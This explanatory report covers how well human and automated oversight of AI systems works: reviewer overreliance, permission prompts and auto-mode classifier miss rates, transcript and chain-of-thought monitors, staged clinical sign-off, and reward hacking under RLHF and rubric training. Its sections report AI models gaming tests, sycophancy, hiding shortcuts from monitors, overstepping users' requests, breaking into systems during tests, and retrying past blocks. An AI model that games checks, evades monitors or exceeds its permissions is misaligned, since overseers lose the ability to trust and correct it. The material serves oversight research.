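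In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to a version of GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right on 75% of the questions, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

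The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it. The answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also got a list, written by GPT-4, of smaller questions to look into. For example, one question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated an English one about crying at a funeral. GPT-4's answer depended on the meanings of two words, and the list included suggestions to look up both.

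The list did not help, as people who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Another ten people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers. The lists themselves may have been part of the problem, because experts thought only about 40% of the smaller questions were likely to lead to useful research.

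Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Paying $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the answer. A wrong answer can contain many true statements. For example, an AI system might quote a rule of contract law correctly but apply it to the wrong party. A reviewer who looked up the rule would be reassured, even though looking it up could not reveal the mistake. To guard against this, a designer could specify beforehand what finding would show the answer to be wrong and have the reviewer look for that first.

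In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot answered questions better than the people or the chatbot did alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They think many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. That strategy works only while people know things that the model does not. Current models know far more than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, so reviewers have fewer mistakes to find and more reason to assume the model is right.

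### Evidence without a verdict

Reviewers may do better if the AI system shows them what it found but not what it concluded. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. People judged whether each sentence was factually accurate. On their own, they were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7%.

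The researchers first looked for sentences where people could still improve on the fact-checker. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured how often its verdicts agreed. For 280 sentences, no more than 62% of the verdicts agreed. The fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, while a majority vote among people was right on 71.3%. Letting people decide these sentences and the fact-checker decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

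They then tested nine kinds of help on different groups of people. Showing people the fact-checker's search results and quotations from its sources, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only kind that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, people with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the two groups did about equally well (64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help).

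Adding the reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than people without help, even though Jain and colleagues had warned them in several places that the material could be misleading. Showing people one argument for the sentence and one against it, as in a debate, made no measurable difference, perhaps because they ignored both.

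When people saw only the evidence and their answers were combined by majority vote, they were right about 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. About 167 mistakes remained. Roughly 125 of these were in sentences that no person reviewed because the fact-checker was confident about them. Designers can use an AI system's confidence to decide where people's help is most useful, but people who see only the cases it is unsure about can't catch its confident mistakes.

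The benefit of showing evidence also disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of participants, people without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set. Evidence no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and also showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence score made people less accurate than giving them no help. Designers therefore have to retest a format that works for new reviewers once those reviewers have had practice.

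Asking people for their own answer first may not be enough to keep their judgment independent. Recchia and colleagues did this in both studies, but participants could only guess at that point. A stricter procedure would have reviewers finish their research and record a verdict before seeing the AI's answer, though neither group of researchers tested it.

### Asking experts what they can rule out

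Some questions require knowledge of several fields, so no single expert can check the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) suggests asking each expert only about their own field. A cardiologist might not know what is wrong with a patient but could still rule out heart disease.

Their method works with multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one expert's field. For each question, the organiser picks an expert at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. If the expert says no, the organiser records that option as ruled out and notes whether the AI system had chosen it. With K options, and q as the share of these questions on which the system avoided the ruled-out option, the system's accuracy is estimated as:

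accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, and the system avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time. The ruled-out diagnosis is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones, so a wrong answer matches it one time in three, and a right answer never does. Since 10% of the system's answers match it, about 30% must be wrong, and the system's accuracy is about 70%. The formula gives the same result: 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

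Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so to match the precision of a given number of full answers, the organiser needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many "no" answers, where A is the system's accuracy. In the example, that factor is about 3.9. In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, a model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and was right about a fifth of the time, which would make the factor about 70.

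Their experiments confirmed that the estimates are right on average but can be imprecise. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, 300 ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 77.0%, close to the model's score of 78.0% on the full answer key. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points across three runs, compared with 1.7 points for 300 full answers. With enough ruled-out options to match the expected precision of full answers, the standard deviation fell to 2.2 points. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automated search for better AI agents, and the resulting agents outperformed hand-designed ones on three tests.

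The researchers generated the "no" answers from answer keys instead of asking experts, so none were wrong. Real experts would make mistakes, and the formula magnifies the effect. If their mistakes changed q by one percentage point, the estimated accuracy would change by three points with four options and by 15 points with 16. Yin and colleagues mention biased or uncertain experts and overlapping fields as problems for future versions.

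The method also estimates a system's accuracy across many questions, which is different from deciding whether to accept a particular answer. Suppose the system wrongly diagnoses heart disease, and the organiser asks one of four specialists at random. The cardiologist would rule out heart disease, and the specialist in the patient's actual illness would identify it. The other two could only rule out illnesses in their own fields, so the error would go undetected half the time. To check that one diagnosis, the organiser would do better to ask the cardiologist.

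## How do simplified oversight tasks perform in real use?

Companies already give simplified oversight tasks to people and models, and some have published results on how well these work. One of the simplest tasks is answering a permission prompt. Before an AI coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code runs a command or changes a file, it can pause and show the user that one action to approve or reject.

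### Clicking "approve"

Users approve almost all of the commands Claude Code asks to run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate was 97% by August 2026. Most commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic had to plant dangerous commands to find out how often users approve them.

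In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers did much worse than the untrained observers in the visual search experiments, even though the dangerous command was in plain view.

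The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. But real users also try to avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

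The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans are harder to judge than single commands, but they come up less often and describe work the user cares about. Some of these rejections are surely matters of taste, so the 39% overstates how often users catch faults. Still, a designer who replaces one decision about a plan with a hundred decisions about commands may get less scrutiny, even though each decision is easier.

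### A classifier in place of the prompt

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a model decides whether each risky action can go ahead. According to Anthropic, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them later with version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which ran on the model Sonnet 4.6 in the original version.

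The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and its instructions are to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the same model looks again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| What Anthropic measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
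| False passes on 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |
| False passes on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

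In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. It is easy to tell whether a command deletes something, but whether the user meant to allow it depends on the whole conversation. Anthropic found no change to the instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

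Other improvements came from letting the classifier look up facts. Uploading code can be routine or a serious leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public, so the system now checks which it is before the upload runs. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier before and after changes of this kind. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% but cautions that neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use.

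The classifier did much better than the paid testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. The overlap between the two shows how little a tired human reviewer would add:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier both had to approve every command, 110 dangerous commands would still have gone through, instead of the 116 that the classifier alone would have let through. The testers caught about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% of all dangerous commands, so the classifier would have stopped most of the commands they caught anyway.

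The experiment compares the classifier with people who click through prompts. Anthropic calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic also compared real sessions that a safety system had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

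Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much harder test of 128 scenarios where it was unclear what the user had permitted. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The testers deliberately chose difficult scenarios, so 81% is not a typical rate. Some of the misses were exposure failures, because many of the risky actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier.

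When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and can try something else. A mistaken block therefore usually requires only one retry, but an agent that keeps trying to do something dangerous also gets more than one chance. After three blocks in a row, the system escalates to the user. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three would pass would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Similar attempts would probably succeed or fail together, which would lower that figure, but the risk from a persistent agent is still higher than the rate for one action.

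### Monitors that read the record afterwards

Auto mode checks an action before it happens. Many monitors instead read the record of an agent's work, score how suspicious it looks, and pass the most suspicious records to a person. If an agent produces 10,000 records a day and the reviewers can read 50, the monitor mainly has to rank the bad records in the top 50. This is easier for a weak model than giving a final verdict, because a false alarm only takes up some of a reviewer's time.

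A company can run a filter that takes little compute before the monitor. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. A first scan searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that had them. A person who spent one minute on each of these 9.2 million transcripts would need more than 75 working years.

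The scan found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious. An earlier search had covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed one of the four incidents because that transcript wasn't among them. The wider scan makes this kind of exposure failure less likely, but a break-in that left none of the listed signs would still not have reached Claude.

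An overseer can also find a problem without stopping it. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to a case in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI did not stop the run until two and a half hours after that. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work continues, from a gate that can halt the work. If an agent can delete a database in seconds, even a perfect advisory monitor would be too late to prevent the damage.

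Rein adds that the records need protection. Recent misbehaving agents left plenty of evidence in their logs and reasoning, but an agent that could alter the logging system could hide its misbehavior from any monitor that relies on that system.

### What a monitor needs to see

Reasoning models write out intermediate thoughts before they act, which a monitor can sometimes read. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the agent's actions. The agent often stated outright that it planned to cheat, so the monitor only had to recognise the plan.

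A later OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), found that a weak monitor watching a strong agent does better with more time to reason, and that the extra time helps more when the monitor can read the agent's reasoning. Designers can therefore partly compensate for a monitor's weakness by showing it the agent's reasoning and letting it reason for longer.

Anthropic found the opposite when it designed auto mode. Its classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own messages or the results from its tools. Adding those messages and results made the classifier worse at judging actions that went beyond users' requests. For example, an agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it, and the classifier might accept that claim. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier wrongly allowed even fewer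 actions, but it began to block things users had plainly asked for.

These results are consistent if they depend on the kind of fault. An agent that intends to cheat may reveal this in its reasoning, at least until training teaches it not to. An overeager agent believes that its action is fine, and its account of the action will defend it. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary, and a designer could run them separately so that an agent's justifications don't affect the check on its actions.

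An agent's reasoning is less useful to overseers when the agent is simply mistaken. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, judge whether other models had analysed security flaws in code correctly. The jury saw the code, the full reasoning, the final answer and even the reference answer. It chose the right label (correct, partly correct or incorrect) for 42% of the analyses by DeepSeek-14B. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across analyses by three models, the jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

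In one case, the model claimed that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy of the text. The claim is wrong because the program stops at the same null character when it measures the text and when it copies it. Two human reviewers rejected the analysis, but the jury accepted it unanimously. When Li and colleagues required the jury to quote evidence from the code for each condition, it judged almost nothing correct. The test had only 59 tasks, but the jury had far more help than a monitor would have in real use. Judging these arguments required knowledge of how the code behaves, and neither the reasoning nor the reference answer was a substitute for it.

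### Can outsiders tell how well a monitor works?

AI companies publish little about how often their internal monitors miss things. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its employees' use of Claude, with separate sections on reviews after the fact and on measures that block actions. In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reviewed the report's section on misaligned models.

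Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards were strong. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

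Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so it doesn't provide its own miss rate. It does suggest that readers of the public version would have been too optimistic. A company could let outsiders judge its monitoring more directly by having an independent group plant known faults in the records and publishing how many the monitor and the human reviewers caught.

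### Signing off in stages

Another way to reduce an overseer's work is to start with full review and cut back as the system builds a record. On October 5, 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot lasts one year and covers treatments applied to the skin. The system can choose only from a short list of these treatments, which limits the harm from mistakes and makes each prescription easier to check.

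Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians review the AI system's work in three stages. For the first 100 patients, they approve every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, they review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

Suppose the physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions. As with planted faults, a clean run of n cases rules out only error rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so the system could still be wrong about 3% of the time. Longer runs narrow the range:

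| Prescriptions reviewed without an error | Error rate still compatible with the record, up to | Wrong prescriptions per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

These figures assume that the physicians catch every error. If they catch only half, a clean run of 100 is compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. A physician who sees the system's choice before forming an opinion may well miss some errors, as the testers did with permission prompts. But a trained doctor reviewing a patient's case has much more reason to pay attention.

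The overall rate could also hide a problem with one treatment. If the first 100 patients were spread evenly over five treatments, each treatment would have only 20 prescriptions, and 20 prescriptions without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. Utah's earlier pilot, in which a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, handles this better. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers sample about 10%. Jarmak similarly advises extending a coding agent's authority one type of action at a time and not counting success at one type as evidence about another.

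Unlike the reviews described above, sampling is mainly useful for detecting that the system has become worse. If reviewers check one prescription in ten, a particular patient's wrong prescription has a 90% chance of going unseen. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week and its error rate rises to 2% after an update. A weekly sample of 20 has about a 35% chance of including at least one of that week's four errors. On average, reviewers would notice in the third week, by which time about 12 patients would have had the wrong treatment. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for a drug with a narrow margin between a helpful and a dangerous dose.

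In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous". But Hooper Lundy also reports that the known incidents were rated, in a comparison with supervising clinicians' decisions, as posing no more than a minor-to-moderate risk to patients. That is reassuring about the errors reviewers found, but it is little evidence about errors in prescriptions that nobody sampled.

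### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act is more demanding on paper. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
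- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

The article also sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have verified it separately, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. Separate verification guards against the false expectations that can weaken two-person checks.

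Article 14 describes what an overseer must be able to do, but sets no limit on how often they may be wrong. The permission prompt lets users refuse any command, but testers still approved 86% of the dangerous ones.

The EU planned to apply these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. It has since postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

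## What happens when a system is trained against a simple check?

Designers usually measure a check's error rate on output from models that weren't trained to pass it. But companies also use checks in training, rewarding a model each time its output passes. Such training changes which faults remain in the output, so a check that was reliable beforehand may not be afterwards.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 financial reports, and 200 of them contain a mistake. A check on whether the figures match their sources catches 180 of the 200 and never rejects a sound report. The company then trains the system until every report passes, which could happen in two ways:

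| | Before training | If the system learns to avoid mistakes | If it learns to make only mistakes the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that pass | 820 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reports with a mistake | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Reports with a mistake that pass | 20 | 20 | 200 |

The score is perfect in both cases, so the company can't use it to tell them apart. Either way, the check now passes every faulty report instead of one in ten, because training has removed all the mistakes it could catch. Real training usually produces a mixture of the two. Training improves the part of a report's quality that the check measures, whether or not the rest improves. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score by exploiting the difference between what the check measures and the report's overall quality.

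### Training on human approval

Many chatbots learn from human approval. People rate a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot is trained to get high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes people worse at judging the answers. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

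They trained the question-answering model with two different rewards, one based on ratings of similar answers and one based on general preferences between chatbots.

| | Questions, ratings of similar answers | Questions, general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 42.9% and 58.5% | 40.8% and 48.2% | 31.3% and 45.7% |
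| Change in false passes among wrong outputs | +24.1 points | +23.5 points | +18.3 points |

The outputs hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the model whose approval rose by 9.4. In the programming task, the reward was a simple check that a program passed the two easiest of its tests, out of an average of 34. After training, the model wrote more programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the students thought of, and its programs were harder to read.

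These models were small and the judges had little time, but later work has found related problems in widely used systems. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models often become more likely to agree with a user's mistakes after this kind of training. It traces this to flaws in people's comparisons, which shape the reward used to train the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

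### Rubrics as rewards

Developers now often train models with rubrics, which replace a general rating with a weighted checklist of narrow criteria written for a particular request. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. This lets developers train models on tasks such as medical advice, where there is no single right answer to compare with.

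In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria in each field.

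Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. They then worked out what share of these, by weight, all three panel models rejected:

| New passes that the whole panel rejected | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

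The weak judge's error rate before training did little to indicate this. It had wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on the untrained model's medical answers, but by the end of training, most of the new "improvements" it rewarded were not real.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that covered only some of them. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state. In the rest, it accepted something related to the criterion but less specific. Splitting compound criteria into single questions could reduce the first kind of mistake, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

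A better judge did not solve the problem either, because the rubrics left things out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained medical model with the one trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

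This is likely because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind of criterion, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. Even a judge that applies such a list perfectly will miss a false statement that no criterion covers, which is an exposure failure.

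This explanation is based on correlations, and the verdicts without a rubric also came from models, which may have their own biases. But the strong judge cut the loss in overall quality by more than half in both subjects.

### Repairs to the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the model couldn't rely on any one criterion earning a reward every time. They tracked quality with a stronger judge that was not used in training.

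Without the repair, the training judge's score on a set of medical questions rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell. Yang and colleagues point out that if the stronger judge were simply too strict, its scores would be lower throughout, but they would not fall while the training judge's rose.

The repair raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 points on science questions, but made no difference in one set-up. It reduced the later decline without preventing it. For the largest model on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without the repair and 16.4 points when the method ignored half the criteria.

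Yang and colleagues show that, averaged over many steps, ignoring randomly chosen criteria pushes the model in the same direction as using the full rubric. The method mainly adds noise, especially when an answer's advantage depends on a single criterion. This may be why it slows reward hacking but doesn't stop it.

Randomly ignoring criteria is less effective when several of them state the same requirement. If the method ignores each of three such criteria independently with a 50% chance, it removes the requirement on only one step in eight (0.5³). Ignoring all three together with the same chance removes it on half of the steps. When Yang and colleagues grouped similar criteria in this way, the scores given by the stronger judge improved further.

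Stopping early would have worked better than either repaired version. On science questions, the largest model's score peaked at 67.5% without any repair, while the repaired versions had fallen to about 53% by the end of training. But the training judge's score keeps rising, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. Yang and colleagues used the stronger judge instead, which cost 20 times as much.

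Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no other judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this measure and the panel's score peaked within 100 training steps of each other.

Other methods change the rubric's content rather than ignoring random criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs a rubric's defects before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while keeping the original requirements.

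### Training on the model's written reasoning

Training can also affect the evidence that a monitor relies on. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes measurements from a small run in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

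| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model was probably cheating more and mentioning it less often, so anyone who counted only the words would have wrongly concluded that it was cheating much less. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features that suggest them, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

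A monitor that depends on the model mentioning its shortcuts would miss at least 11.2% of them at the start of this run and at least 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the pressure made the model mention them less often. Reading the reasoning was still useful, since the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

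### Right answers by the wrong route

The most common check in mathematics and science is whether the final answer is right. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied how often models pass this check without using the skill that a problem is meant to test. In one example, a model had to identify a thallium compound given that it is 81% metal. The model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the percentage fitted, and stopped without ruling out thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%) by calculating their percentages.

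Ren and colleagues had a panel of models look for such shortcuts in solutions by 11 models. The panel found them in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to Humanity's Last Exam. Among answers marked correct on the two harder sets, the share that relied on a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Judged against human experts' verdicts, the panel missed 39% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of honest solutions, so the true rates may be higher.

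Checking each step was a poor way to find these shortcuts. Ren and colleagues gave a step checker 109 correct solutions that used a shortcut and 117 that did not. It passed 14.7% of the shortcut solutions and flagged 53.0% of the honest ones, usually for small slips. They put its precision at about 42%, meaning that most of the solutions it flagged were honest. (The two error rates imply about 60% for this set, so the 42% may assume a mixture in which shortcuts are rarer.) A step checker looks for wrong steps, but every step in the thallium solution is right. The solution is flawed because the model left out the steps that would have ruled out the alternatives.

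How much a shortcut matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. Another problem is to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. One model estimated their size and tested nearby numbers until it found them. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But anyone can confirm that the six numbers are consecutive primes and multiply them, and no other set of primes has the same product. An overseer who only needs the answer can therefore accept it, though it is very little evidence that the model can do number theory.

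To discourage shortcuts, Ren and colleagues told three models to state their planned derivation first and allowed them to say that they could not solve a problem rigorously. The share of solutions with a shortcut fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of problems they solved correctly without a shortcut fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%.

The study does not show that training caused the shortcuts, and newer models often take fewer. The rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, before rising to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

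### Training for answers that are easy to check

Developers can also use training to make an overseer's job easier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, wanted solutions that a weaker reader could follow. They trained three kinds of model in repeated rounds:

- a small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct
- a "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts
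- a "sneaky" prover earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

Unlike an ordinary rubric, the check improves along with the system. The verifier trains on the sneaky prover's solutions, which show where it is weak. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. A clear argument therefore isn't by itself evidence of honesty, since training can make wrong solutions more convincing too. The method also needs problems with known answers, because otherwise the developer can't tell which prover to reward.

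Training a model to produce solutions that are easy to check can also make its answers less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls this loss the legibility tax and tries to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. The solver finds the answer and does not change during training. The translator learns to rewrite the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check.

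Solutions became easier to check without losing accuracy, although the paper proposes studies with people to measure the improvement properly. It also suggests another possible cause of the tax: the original provers could not reason before writing their solutions. If so, letting them reason first might recover some of the accuracy without a translator. Using a translator also adds the risk that it writes a clean argument that differs from the one the solver used. The paper's reward is designed to make being both faithful and clear the translator's best strategy.

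### Hidden, fresh and held-out checks

Hiding a check's questions from the system does little to protect the check if its verdicts still affect the reward, because training reinforces whatever passes, whether or not the system knows the questions. OpenAI has also found that its models increasingly reason about how someone might be grading or overseeing them, so a designer can't assume that a hidden check will stay hidden.

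Keeping the verdicts out of training is safer but may not be enough. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward came only from the two easy tests, not from the students' verdicts. The students' error rate still rose by 14 points, because they also relied on a few easy tests. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49). A hidden check therefore has to test for different faults than the training check does. If a company trains its report writer on whether figures match their sources, a second, secret comparison of figures will add little, but a check for missing liabilities could reveal much more.

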